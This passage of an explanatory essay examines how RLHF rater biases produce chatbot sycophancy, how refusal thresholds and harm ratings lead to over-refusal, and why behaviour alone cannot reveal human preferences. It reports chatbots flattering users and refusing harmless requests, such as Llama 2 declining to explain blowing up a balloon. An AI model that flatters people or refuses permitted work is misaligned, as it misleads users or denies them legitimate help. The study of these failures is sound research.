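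Users' ratings are a plausible cause, but OpenAI described its diagnosis as an early assessment and changed several things at once. It also thought ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made sycophancy worse in some cases. Training the same update with and without the thumbs data would have tested the cause more clearly, but OpenAI's accounts include no such comparison.

### Tired raters

Paid raters who judge other people's conversations have less reason to enjoy the flattery, but their working conditions could bias them in other ways. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that long exposure to stressful or distressing work changes which answers raters prefer. For example, a rater at the end of a hard shift might favour a soothing answer they would have found empty in the morning.

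Suppose raters choose the flattering answer 45% of the time when they are rested and 65% when they are exhausted, and half of all ratings come from exhausted raters. The flattering answer then gets 55% of the votes. If the model starts out equally likely to give either answer and t = 0.1, training on the rested ratings alone would reduce flattery to about 12%, but training on all the ratings would raise it to about 88%. Checking whether raters agree would not reveal the problem if they all got tired at the same time.

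So far this is only a hypothesis. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk measured no such effect, and they acknowledge that most public evidence of strain comes from people who screen harmful content rather than compare chatbot answers. They suggest auditing finished models for signs such as unusually intense emotional validation, although ordinary sycophancy could presumably produce similar signs. A developer could test the idea more directly by showing raters the same pairs of answers early and late in a shift.

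### Penalising agreement

If the reward favours agreement too much, a developer can subtract a penalty from the reward for answers that agree with a false belief. Shapira and colleagues worked out the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing how often the model gives such answers. In the café example the penalty is 0.405, which cancels the reward gap and keeps flattery at 50%. In general, it is t × ln(M/H), where M is the average of exp(reward/t) among answers that agree with the mistake and H is the same average among honest answers. If H is larger than M, no penalty is needed.

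They proved that, among the models that meet this condition, the resulting one is closest to what ordinary RLHF would have produced, so it should keep as much as possible of whatever else the model learned from raters. But the penalty only prevents an increase, so a chatbot that flattered people half the time before training would still do so afterwards.

The method also needs a program that can reliably detect agreement, which is difficult when users only hint at their views. If the program misses a subtle kind of flattery, training will favour that kind. The penalty also applies only when the user is wrong, so the developer has to know when the user is wrong. This is easy for a question about a capital city, but much harder for a quarrel between sisters. The developer cannot use the ratings to decide, since the penalty is supposed to correct them.

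Shapira and colleagues did not test their penalty in training. They point to Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who reduced sycophancy by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward before choosing the best of several answers. It is still unclear whether the smallest possible penalty preserves more of the benefits of RLHF than a cruder one.

Shapira and colleagues also think their analysis supports replacing human feedback with explicit rules or AI raters. AI raters would help if they chose sycophantic answers less often than people do, but in tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet picked the more sycophantic answer about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. A written rule against flattery might reduce this preference, but a developer would need to check.

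### Have newer models improved?

The best evidence on how common sycophancy is comes from tests of models that developers have since replaced. Cheng and colleagues ran their tests between March and August 2025, so their results don't show whether models released in 2026 are less sycophantic.

They do allow a comparison between a GPT-4o version from November 2024, before the withdrawn update, and GPT-5, released after it. When the models took a clear position on requests for advice, both approved of the user about 91% of the time. GPT-5 took a position more often, so it explicitly approved 1,186 times, compared with 577 for GPT-4o.

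But GPT-5 explicitly approved of statements about harmful or dishonest acts less often than GPT-4o did, 284 times compared with 931, out of about 6,400 statements each. Its count was lower mostly because it seldom took any explicit position, and some of its other answers may have helped the user without comment. So GPT-5 was more sycophantic than GPT-4o on one measure, less on another and about the same on a third.

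It seems possible to reduce sycophancy. Stanford University reports that the researchers have modified models to make them less sycophantic, and that even telling a model to begin its answer with "wait a minute" makes it more critical. To find out whether developers have made similar progress, someone would have to give current models the same requests and also examine the answers that take no side.

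## When judged harm becomes a rule for refusing requests

Raters who like flattery can make a chatbot too eager to please. If raters or the people who write a chatbot's rules misjudge danger, the chatbot can end up refusing harmless requests or helping with harmful ones.

A developer usually starts with a list of worries, such as weapons, hate speech or the theft of personal data. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI turns such worries into training. Each safety-related request belongs to a category with a written policy that separates safe answers from unsafe ones. One model is given the policy and answers requests, a second model discards the answers that break the policy, and the chatbot learns to imitate the rest. Reinforcement learning then rewards the chatbot for following the policy. Under OpenAI's older rules on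 wrongdoing, the chatbot had to refuse any request that looked too much like one for criminal advice.

Most of the human judgment in this process goes into the categories and policies. Developers can also have people rate how harmful requests are and train a system on those ratings.

### When refusing is worth the cost

Suppose that answering a harmful request costs C_harm, refusing a harmless one costs C_refusal, and the chatbot's other decisions cost nothing. If p is the chance that a request is harmful, answering costs p × C_harm on average and refusing costs (1 − p) × C_refusal. Refusing is cheaper when p × C_harm is larger than (1 − p) × C_refusal, which gives this rule:

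refuse if p > C_refusal / (C_harm + C_refusal)

If answering a harmful request does 9 units of harm and refusing a harmless one does 1, the chatbot should refuse when the chance of harm is above 10%. If the developer overstates the first figure tenfold, as 90, the threshold falls to 1/91, or about 1.1%. The chatbot will then refuse a request with a 5% chance of harm, which it should answer.

Overstating the odds of harm tenfold has the same effect on the refusal threshold as overstating its severity tenfold. A developer who cares ten times as much as other people about preventing harm would also choose the 1.1% threshold, without being wrong about any fact. Someone who sees only which requests the chatbot refuses can't tell which of these explains the threshold.

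C_harm should include only the harm that a refusal prevents. If half of the people with bad intentions would find the same information through a search engine, refusal prevents half as much harm, so C_harm falls from 9 to 4.5 and the threshold rises to 18%.

### Why most alarms can be false

The chance that a suspicious request is harmful also depends on how common harmful requests are. If 10 requests in 10,000 are harmful, a filter that catches 90% of them but also flags 2% of the harmless ones will flag 9 harmful requests and about 200 harmless ones. Only about 4% of the requests it flags are harmful.

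If each harmful answer does 9 units of harm and each refusal of a harmless request does 1, refusing every flagged request prevents 81 units of harm but does about 200 units to users with harmless requests. The refusals would be worthwhile only if the filter flagged fewer than about 0.8% of harmless requests. A developer who thinks each harmful answer does 90 units of harm will believe that the refusals prevent 810 units, and will keep them.

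Testing can hide the problem. If half of the requests in a test are harmful, about 98% of the same filter's flags will be right. The developer needs to know how often people make harmful requests in actual use, as well as how often the filter errs on harmful and harmless requests.

### What harm ratings measure

Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, asked 100 people recruited online to rate the harmfulness of 150 requests on a scale from 0 to 100. Most of the requests were borderline. Ghafouri and colleagues used these ratings, along with PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbots' answers, to ask whether such ratings express preferences at all. They distinguish four types of response:

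| Type | What lies behind the rating | One person's scores for the same answer |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No view, but the task requires a rating | 10, 50 and 100 for a polite reply to "Hello" |
| Constructed preference | A view formed on the spot from whatever stands out | 87 and 54 for a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model |
| Measurement artifact | Confusion or careless reading | 47 and 1 for a reply that only repeated the question |
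| Genuine preference | A real attitude, though perhaps an unsettled one | 63 and 85 for agreeing with a political statement |

They propose several ways to tell these apart. A developer can repeat a question later, and a large change in the answer suggests a non-attitude. Rewording the question can expose a constructed preference, and reversing the order of two answers can show whether a rater is taking shortcuts. Ghafouri and colleagues tried repetition and rewording on the existing data but did not run the order test.

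The researchers found 44 cases in PRISM in which someone had scored an identical answer to an identical request at least 15 points apart. The average gap was 35 points. They classed 25 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine preference. These figures don't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers looked only at inconsistent ratings. They also classified each case partly by whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, which helps explain why they classed every inconsistent rating of a greeting or similar pleasantry as a non-attitude.

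The rewording test used three pairs of requests from the harm ratings. One researcher had judged the two requests in each pair equivalent in meaning. In 16.7% of cases, a person's ratings of the two requests differed by more than 30 points. One person rated a request for dangerous help with a nuclear reactor 100 and a reworded version 0.

These swings affect training data differently. Many people also rated two versions of a software security question differently, but the changes went in both directions and the averages were 48 and 49. For the reactor requests, the averages were 80 and 65. Adding more raters would cancel out the noise in the software ratings but not remove the 15-point difference between the reactor ratings.

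The main figures from Ghafouri and colleagues, 18.6% of harm verdicts flipped and a shift of 13.2 points, overstate the effect of removing inconsistent raters. The 13.2 points is the gap between the more and less consistent halves of the raters, so dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

The study simulated verdicts by panels of five raters. Panels of more consistent raters reached a different verdict from panels drawn from all raters on 17 of the 150 requests, and panels of less consistent raters did so on 11. The two counts add up to 18.7% of the requests, which may explain the headline figure. But leaving out the inconsistent raters changed the verdict on only 17 requests, or about 11%.

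### Does inconsistency mean there is no preference?

In this analysis, Ghafouri and colleagues measured consistency by comparing how much a person's ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy or child harm, with how much they varied across random groups of requests. The more consistent raters gave higher harm ratings. This might mean that careful people see more danger, but it could also result from how consistency was measured.

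By that measure, a rater who gives 90 to everything about weapons looks more consistent than one who gives 10 to a question about the history of weapons and 90 to a request for building instructions, even though the second rater is making a sensible distinction. Li and colleagues deliberately chose requests that ranged from harmless to harmful, so some of the apparent inconsistency was probably good judgment. If those raters are removed, a system could learn to refuse whole topics.

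Repeating or rewording a question avoids this problem, but a rater whose ratings change may still have a preference. A harm rating combines a prediction of what an AI's answer would lead to with a judgment of how bad that would be. Someone can firmly oppose reactor accidents without knowing which technical instructions would cause one, and an engineer's explanation might make that person's ratings much more consistent. More information seems less likely to help someone who rates the same greeting 10 and then 100.

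Ghafouri and colleagues think carelessness can't explain most of the inconsistency in the harm ratings, because the data excluded people who failed attention checks and the remaining raters rated clear cases sensibly.

Age, education, politics and other traits did little to predict which raters would be inconsistent, so developers can't use those traits to recruit more reliable ones. They would have to test the raters they have by repeating some items. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items would add $250 to a $5,000 rating job.

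### From refusals to partial answers

Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. *XSTest* (2023), an early set of tests for it, found substantial over-refusal in several leading models of the time. One version of Meta's Llama 2 would not explain how to blow up a balloon and replied that the question was not meaningful. The researchers blamed oversensitivity to particular words. If "blow up" appears mostly in harmful training examples, a model can learn to refuse harmless requests that contain the phrase.

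By 2025 OpenAI was moving away from a simple choice between answering and refusing. Yuan and colleagues argue that this choice works badly for subjects such as biology and computer security, where the same information can serve good and bad purposes. For GPT-5, OpenAI introduced what it calls *safe completions*. During training, each answer to a safety-related request gets a score from 0 to 1 for helpfulness, h, and another for safety, s:

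reward = h × s

Suppose a full answer to a risky chemistry question scores 1 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, so its reward is 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, giving a reward of 0.1. A general explanation without the dangerous details might score 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, giving a reward of 0.6, so training favours the explanation. OpenAI also changed its policy on wrongdoing so that the test is whether an answer would make harm materially easier, instead of whether the user seemed to be requesting criminal advice.

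OpenAI tested the method on two models that differed only in their safety training. Outside reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policies compared how the models answered real ChatGPT requests related to illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of answers safe for the model trained with the new method, compared with 87% for the model trained to refuse. They found the new model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. In automated grading, the new model was slightly less safe on openly malicious requests about wrongdoing, though the researchers think these extra failures were probably less severe. The results are encouraging, but OpenAI was testing its own method.

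A false alarm does less harm if the chatbot gives a partial answer instead of refusing. In the example with 10,000 requests, suppose a harmless user loses 0.3 units from a partial answer instead of 1 from a refusal, and the partial answer still prevents as much harm as a refusal would. The 200 false alarms then lose users about 60 units in total, while the filter prevents 81 units of harm, so the filter becomes worth using. But the safety score still depends on a written policy and an AI judge. If the policy exaggerates a danger, the chatbot will give vague answers where it once refused.

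Other researchers have tried to make refusals more useful. *ALTSTEER* (2026), for example, leaves unchanged which requests a model refuses, but steers its refusals towards explanations and constructive alternatives.

Recent results from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, are mixed. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, the safety report published with the model, Anthropic describes the model's rate of over-refusal as among the lowest of any recent model. However, Anthropic also reports that in cyber-related coding tests, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. A lower threshold for refusal would produce that pattern even if Sonnet 5 were no better at recognising danger.

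Comparing rates from different years is risky because the tests change. For instance, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 introduced harder safeguard tests.

Separate filters can also block requests. According to The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*, Anthropic said that the filters on Claude Fable 5 were triggered in under 5% of sessions and sometimes caught harmless requests. That figure includes justified interventions, so it is not an over-refusal rate. But if the filters were triggered in 4% of sessions and one session in a thousand was harmful, the intervention would be justified in at most 2.5% of the sessions where it occurred. The article also reports that blocked requests went to another Claude model, which would make a false alarm less disruptive than a refusal.

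### A feared harm put to the test

One of the main reasons for strict refusals is developers' fear that a chatbot could help a novice make a dangerous virus. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested part of this fear in a laboratory with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to use only the internet and half to use the internet plus leading chatbots with their safety filters switched off.

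Four of the 77 people with chatbots (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). In the chatbot group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the other group, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The chatbot group also got further through most of the tasks. In an analysis added afterwards, the researchers pooled results across tasks and estimated that chatbots made completing the core tasks 1.3 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.35.

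Experts and experienced forecasters had expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the chatbot group to succeed. If the estimate of 1.3 is right, chatbots added about two percentage points to the internet group's 6.6%, rather than the expected 15. The participants may have overrated chatbots too. Over the eight weeks, people without a chatbot became more convinced that one would have helped, while people who had one became less convinced that it did. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

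So the forecasters seem to have overestimated how much these chatbots would help these novices. The trial can't show that the danger is small in general. Only nine people completed the core tasks, so the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It did not test trained scientists, who might be better at spotting a chatbot's mistakes, and participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, partly because models and people's skill in using them will improve. The trial used mid-2025 models, so it is weak evidence of how much the models of late 2026 could help.

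The case for precaution depends less on the likely outcome than on the worst one. If a man-made epidemic would do a million times as much harm as a wrongful refusal, it makes sense to refuse even if the chance of causing one is only one in a million. No trial with 153 people could rule out a risk that small. A developer can also reverse an unnecessary refusal later, but can't take back instructions that someone has already used.

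But a chatbot that followed this argument literally would refuse almost any biology question with a conceivable link to disease, including questions from people developing vaccines, and those refusals could also lead to deaths. The million-to-one ratio is also a human judgment, and people who neglect probability may choose it because an epidemic is frightening to imagine. Precaution is easier to defend for the few requests where an answer would let someone do much more than they could without it, but developers need trials of newer models to identify those requests.

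Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes such a compromise. The company released one model in two forms with different safeguards, and the general-use form blocks some biology and cybersecurity tasks.

### Harms that raters may overlook

Underestimating a harm instead raises the threshold for refusing. If a harmful answer does 9 units of harm but the developer estimates 0.9, the chatbot will refuse only when the chance of harm exceeds 53%.

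Li and colleagues found that, after allowing for other features, people gave higher ratings to requests involving child harm, self-harm or crime, and lower ratings to those involving psychological or social harm. Raters may be underestimating harms that are slow or hard to see. They may also be right that physical dangers are usually worse, or may simply care about them more. Researchers can't tell which explanation is correct from the ratings alone, and would need to follow what happens to people after they receive the answers.

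A developer can also miss a harm by leaving it out of the categories. Yuan and colleagues compared models on wrongdoing, erotic content, hate and sensitive information, none of which covers sycophancy. A chatbot could do well in all four and still encourage someone to make a ruinous decision.

Raters' standard for harm may also drift. If harmful requests became rare, raters might begin to call milder ones harmful, just as the Harvard students began to call milder faces threatening when threatening ones became scarce. This is a hypothesis for harm labels, which a developer could test by mixing the same borderline requests into two batches, one with many clearly harmful requests and one with few. If people who saw the batch with few rated the borderline requests as more harmful, training on their labels could make a chatbot refuse more often even as harmful requests became rarer.

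## Whether behaviour can reveal which choices are mistakes

Suppose a woman will pay up to $500 to avoid a flight. She may think her chance of dying in a crash is 1 in 10 million and value her life at $5 billion, or she may think the chance is 1 in 10,000 and value her life at $5 million. In both cases the risk multiplied by the loss is $500, and her choice reveals only that product.

She needs different help in each case. Suppose the true risk is 1 in 10 million. If she already knows that, an assistant should book her a train. If she thinks the risk is 1 in 10,000, the assistant should tell her the true figure, because she would pay only 50 cents to avoid the flight if she knew it.

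An assistant that wrongly assumed she knew the risk would repeat the mistake in other decisions. It would spend up to $5,000 of her money on a smoke alarm that cut her risk of death by one in a million, although the alarm is worth only $5 to her. Watching her buy her own smoke alarm would help the assistant correct this, but only if she judges the risk of fire more accurately than the risk of a crash. If she overestimates both risks a thousandfold, she will also be willing to pay $5,000 for the alarm.

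Or she might know the risk, value her life at $5 million, and pay the other $499.50 to avoid several hours of dread. Then she has no false belief to correct.

A system can't find out which of these is true from her behaviour alone, however long it watches her. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

### Why every reward function fits

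Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a pair. The reward function R represents what the person wants, and the *planner* p turns those wants into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's reasoning, including biases and false beliefs. If π is the person's policy, meaning what they would do in every situation, then:

p(R) = π

They assume the system already knows π perfectly, so a lack of data can't be the problem. The system only has to work out which p and R produced π.

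"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" proves that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. One such planner ignores the reward function and always produces the policy. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

Imagine that the woman always takes the train when she could fly. All of these pairs predict that:

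| What she wants | How she chooses | What would help her |
|---|---|---|
| Train 1, plane 0 | Greedy planner: takes the option with the highest immediate reward | Booking trains |
| Train −1, plane 0 | Reversed greedy planner: takes the option with the lowest immediate reward | Booking flights |
| Train 0, plane 0 | Indifferent planner: takes the train whatever the rewards are | Nothing, since she wants nothing |
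| A quick, safe journey | Overestimates the risk of a crash | Telling her the risk |

Armstrong and Mindermann call pairs like the first three "degenerate". Her choices are always right under the greedy planner and always wrong under its reversal. Both planners can fit a whole life as well as one journey. For the greedy planner, the reward function gives 1 for whatever she would do in each situation and 0 for anything else. For the reversed planner, it gives -1 and 0.

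*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that behaviour can't fully determine a reward function, even if people are exactly as noisily rational as the system assumes. For example, adding the same amount to every reward changes no choices. That ambiguity is harmless, and an observer can remove other kinds by watching a person in many different environments. Watching more environments doesn't help when the planner is unknown, because the degenerate pairs of planner and reward function fit what the person does in all of them.

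The system can't protect her by acting cautiously either. *Regret* measures how much worse a policy is than the best one for the true reward function. Using a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues (2017), Armstrong and Mindermann show that whatever the system does, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half the maximum possible regret.

With two options and rewards between −1 and 1, the largest possible regret is 2, which the system incurs if it books a train worth −1 when the plane was worth 1. If it tosses a coin, its average regret is at most 1. Any other strategy has a higher average regret under one of the two reward functions. This guarantee covers the worst case and doesn't mean that the worst case is likely.

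### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

The obvious objection to the first theorem is that a planner that reverses everything is absurd, and that we could rule it out by preferring simpler explanations, as scientists often do when several theories fit the data.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. A program can generate her behaviour from any pair that fits it by applying the planner to the reward function, so no such pair can be much simpler than the behaviour. The degenerate pairs are almost as simple as the behaviour, because a program can build each of them from a description of the behaviour with a few extra lines.

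A realistic account of her is probably longer. It has to specify her biases exactly, and these can be peculiar. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, people's willingness to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The account also has to define what counts as rational, which people dispute. In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about a well-known puzzle over gambles. The participants disagreed about the rational answer, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

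As an invented example, suppose her behaviour takes a million bits to describe, a degenerate pair adds 100 bits and a realistic pair adds 10,000. The usual simplicity rule halves an explanation's weight for every extra bit, so it would overwhelmingly favour the degenerate pair. The claim that realistic pairs are more complex is the least secure part of the argument. Armstrong and Mindermann offer it as a conjecture, partly because nobody has a precise definition of "realistic".

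The reversed version of the correct pair is a problem even without that conjecture. A system that has found her real wants and her real planner can reverse both and predict exactly the same behaviour. The two explanations are about equally long, so simplicity gives little reason to choose the correct one, even though acting on the other would harm her.

The length of a program also depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the program for the correct pair is just "0" and the program for every other pair is very long, but only if they already knew the correct pair. The result therefore holds only for "reasonable" languages, in which steps such as reversing a sign take little code. Even in these languages, a program that is ten bits shorter makes its explanation about a thousand times as likely under the usual rule, so an arbitrary feature of the language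 could decide between her wants and their opposites.

Other measures of simplicity also seem not to rule out degenerate pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that these pairs stay near the minimum complexity when the measure also counts running time. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the three standard degenerate pairs, but a system could then combine two of them, using the indifferent planner in some situations and the greedy planner in the rest.

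### What observers could learn from the brain, or by asking

The theorem covers only what people do. Armstrong and Mindermann use a poker hand to show why it might help to know how people decide. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and think, based on his confidence, that he will.

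If Alice were a computer program, an observer could read the code to see whether she estimated her chance of winning from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether she called because she thought that chance was high or because she thought it was low. But this works only if a variable labelled "chance of winning" really represents that chance. Brains have no such labels, so a neuroscientist who found a signal would still have to decide whether it represented a belief or a wish.

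An observer could also see how Alice plays when she knows Bob's cards, or ask the nervous flyer how likely she thinks a crash is. If the flyer answers "1 in 10,000", most people would conclude that she has overestimated the risk. But her answer is also behaviour, and some planner would produce that answer whatever she believed. To learn anything from it, the observer has to assume that people usually try to say what they think.

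Armstrong and Mindermann use the term *normative* for this kind of assumption, which specifies which wants are plausible or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. A system can't learn such assumptions from observation alone. They compare the problem to David Hume's argument that facts about what is can't establish what ought to be. People often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation.

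Almost everyone would accept the assumption that people don't systematically pursue the opposite of what they want, which is enough to exclude the reversed planner. This makes the theorem less discouraging, because its strangest explanations are also the easiest to reject. Choosing between plausible explanations is much harder. The $499.50 for avoiding dread, like the $7 for avoiding a small chance of a shock, is a mistake under some plausible assumptions about what people want but not under others, so someone has to choose which assumptions to use.

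The same ambiguity arises when a system influences the people it observes. If it shows someone a manipulative advertisement and they buy the product, it could conclude either that they like the product or that it has overridden their judgment, since either would explain the purchase.

### Why better predictions would not be enough

Paul Christiano, who later helped to develop RLHF, had made a related argument in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015). He imagined a system with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The system only had to find a reasonable approximation of what the person wanted. Christiano thought even this easy version of the problem was far from solved.

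A more accurate model is better in most of machine learning, but a perfectly accurate model of the nervous flyer would only reproduce her choice to pay $500 to avoid the flight. To choose better than she does, a system also needs a model of her errors that identifies which parts of her behaviour to discard. Christiano therefore called the error model "the main affair", and thought that writing one down would probably be no easier than writing a complete model of human behaviour.

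Cognitive science might not provide the answer. Christiano guessed that any principled account of what the brain optimises would most likely arrive at something like reproductive success, which isn't what people mean when they ask what someone wants. He also thought science might show that the question is badly defined.

Christiano did accept that simple models of error can work in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another. For example, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes how Google Maps engineers inferred travellers' preferences about traffic, distance, safety and scenery from 110 million trips, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. Travellers know a lot about their usual routes and soon find out if they chose badly. He doubted that the same approach would work for designing a city or running a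 company, where people can't easily see the consequences of their decisions.

### When a wrong model still gives the right answer

Every practical method has to assume something about how people turn their goals into choices, and no such assumption will be exactly right. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) calculates how far real behaviour can depart from the usual assumptions before a system with unlimited data draws the wrong conclusion about what people want.

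A system that assumes noisy rationality will still find the best option as long as people try every option sometimes and choose the best one most often, even if their choices don't otherwise fit that assumption. But it may get the order of the other options wrong. Suppose a person likes A best, then B, then C, but picks A 50% of the time, C 30% and B 20%. The system will correctly infer that A is best but will rank C above B. If A is unavailable, it will then offer C, the option the person likes least.

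The system can get the whole ranking right only if people really are noisily rational, but it can do so even if it misjudges how reliable they are. This doesn't hold for a system that assumes people never err. The warning from Ghosal and colleagues about setting b too high still applies when data are limited, because the system can then mistake a few slips for a preference.

So noisy rationality can account for frequent mistakes, but not for a mistake that makes the wrong option the one chosen most often. The Linda problem is an example, and so is the nervous flyer if she takes the train mainly because she overestimates the risk of flying.

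A system also has to assume what people expect to happen after each action and how much they care about later rewards. Skalse and Abate found that the usual models can fail if either assumption is wrong. Their later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), showed that even an arbitrarily small mistake in either assumption can produce an error of about 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the inferred reward function. An error that large means the inferred function is almost unrelated to the true one.

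When large gains and losses nearly cancel out, a small error about the odds can change what someone chooses. Suppose a person cares only about the average outcome and is offered a fair bet to win or lose a million units. If they think their chance of winning is 50.1%, they will value the bet at 2,000 units and choose it over a guaranteed 1,000. A system that assumes they know the odds are even will conclude that winning matters more to them than losing does, and will keep choosing the bet for them even though it is worth nothing by their own values.

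Tiny differences in behaviour can also matter. Someone who picks A over B 50.1% of the time seems to prefer A, but at 49.9% they would seem to prefer B. People this close to indifference would lose little if the system got their preference backwards, but the measure ignores how strong a preference is. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that a different measure might give milder results, and that ruling out some reward functions in advance could also help, provided the true one isn't among them. They recommend using inferred rewards cautiously and combining behaviour with other sources of data.

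*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) likewise concludes that methods based only on behaviour cannot avoid strong assumptions. It proposes also collecting data on how people behave in tasks where the reward is known.

### Recovering beliefs from other choices

Under the right assumptions, an observer can use people's choices to separate their beliefs from their values. *Scrutiny and Conservatism* (2026) describes a procedure that applies to people who weigh each outcome by its probability. The observer first learns how much a person values various prizes from choices that don't depend on an uncertain event. The observer then asks the person to choose between a bet on that event and a lottery with known odds.

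The nervous flyer could be offered a choice between two tickets. One pays $1,000 if a particular flight crashes, and she is not on that flight. The other pays $1,000 with a probability of 1 in a million. If she takes the first ticket, she thinks the crash is more likely than 1 in a million. The observer could find her estimate by varying the odds on the second ticket, without knowing how she values her life. But she might refuse to profit from a crash, and the observer would then underestimate how likely she thinks a crash is. The procedure also fails for people who neglect probability, like those in the electric-shock experiment.

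Other models allow for some irrationality. *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026) assumes that two systems of thought produce people's choices, and recovers their preferences from how a third option changes the relative odds of choosing the other two. *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) assumes that information takes effort to acquire, and finds that people's decisions can, in principle, reveal even incorrect beliefs to an observer who knows their preferences. If the observer doesn't know the beliefs beforehand, however, the method recovers only some features of one part of the preferences.

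These methods don't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because each begins by ruling out most planners. The results can also fail under slightly weaker assumptions. According to *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (2026), choices reveal how preferences vary if everyone fits a particular model of disappointment aversion, but not if people may fit any model in a broader family that includes it. *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice* (2026) discusses three models of imperfect choice in which more than one explanation can fit the choices, even when the observer has seen a choice from every possible menu.

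An observer who can change what happens to people may learn more than one who only watches. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied simulated users who repeatedly choose between options and learn from the results. The observer sees their choices but not the results. Suppose an option succeeds 40% of the time, but a biased user mistakes half of its failures for successes. The option then seems to that user to succeed 70% of the time, so they behave exactly like an unbiased user whose option really succeeds 70% of the time. In simulations of such fixed biases, even the best possible classifier did no better than chance at telling biased users from unbiased ones.

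The researchers then gave some users a confirmation bias, which made them discount failures of an option they already thought well of. When the observer secretly made that option fail, unbiased users soon abandoned it, but biased users kept choosing it. After 16 rounds, or 27 if the observer had to wait for users to pick the option themselves, the observer could tell from their behaviour whether they were biased in about 95% of cases.

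The same test can reveal nothing about a fixed bias that only makes users overlook successes. Biechy and colleagues also leave open whether an observer could detect confirmation bias just by watching users. They did not test people, and they think 16 forced failures in a row would drive real users away. A user who sticks with an option may also be right about it. Biechy and colleagues would prohibit systems from fabricating results, and they recommend tests that people have agreed to, with low stakes and evidence they can check. For the nervous flyer, that evidence could be the accident statistics.

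## Correcting for error by modelling human biases

Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result applies to a system that considers every possible way that people might turn wants into choices. A system that considers only a few can learn more, because different combinations of wants and biases then usually predict different behaviour. But its designers have to choose which ones to include, so the system's conclusions depend on the designers' assumptions about human psychology being roughly right.

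### Inferring wants and biases together

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, showed how to do this in four steps:

1. Describe a possible person, including what they want, what they believe, how strongly they favour the present and how often they slip.
2. Calculate how likely that person would be to do what the system observed.
3. Multiply the result by how plausible such a person seemed beforehand.
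4. Do the same for every other person on the list, then rescale the results so that they add up to 100%.

This is Bayes' rule, where ∝ means "is proportional to":

P(person | actions) ∝ P(actions | person) × P(person)

Suppose a system watches a woman choose lunch on three days. On the first two, she walks past a doughnut shop and goes in. On the third, she decides where to eat before leaving work and takes a road that leads only to a vegetarian café. A doughnut is worth 8 units to her as soon as she eats it. The café meal is worth either 9 or 7 units, but its benefits come later.

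A noisy-rationality model with b = 1 does not account for the delay. If she prefers the café, the model gives her a 73% chance of choosing it each time, so the chance of these three lunches is 0.27 × 0.27 × 0.73, or about 5%. If she prefers doughnuts, the chance is 0.73 × 0.73 × 0.27, or about 14%. If the system started out treating both preferences as equally likely, its estimate of the probability that she prefers doughnuts rises from 50% to 73%.

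A present-bias model multiplies every later benefit by, say, 0.7. If she prefers the café, a doughnut is still worth 8 to her at the shop door and a café meal only 6.3, so she goes in 85% of the time. At work both meals are in the future, so the café meal is worth 6.3 and the doughnut 5.6, and she chooses the café 67% of the time. The chance of the three lunches is then about 48% if she prefers the café and 30% if she prefers doughnuts. A system using this model will be 61% confident that she prefers the café, although she ate there only once.

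A system that doesn't know whether she is present-biased can consider all four possibilities:

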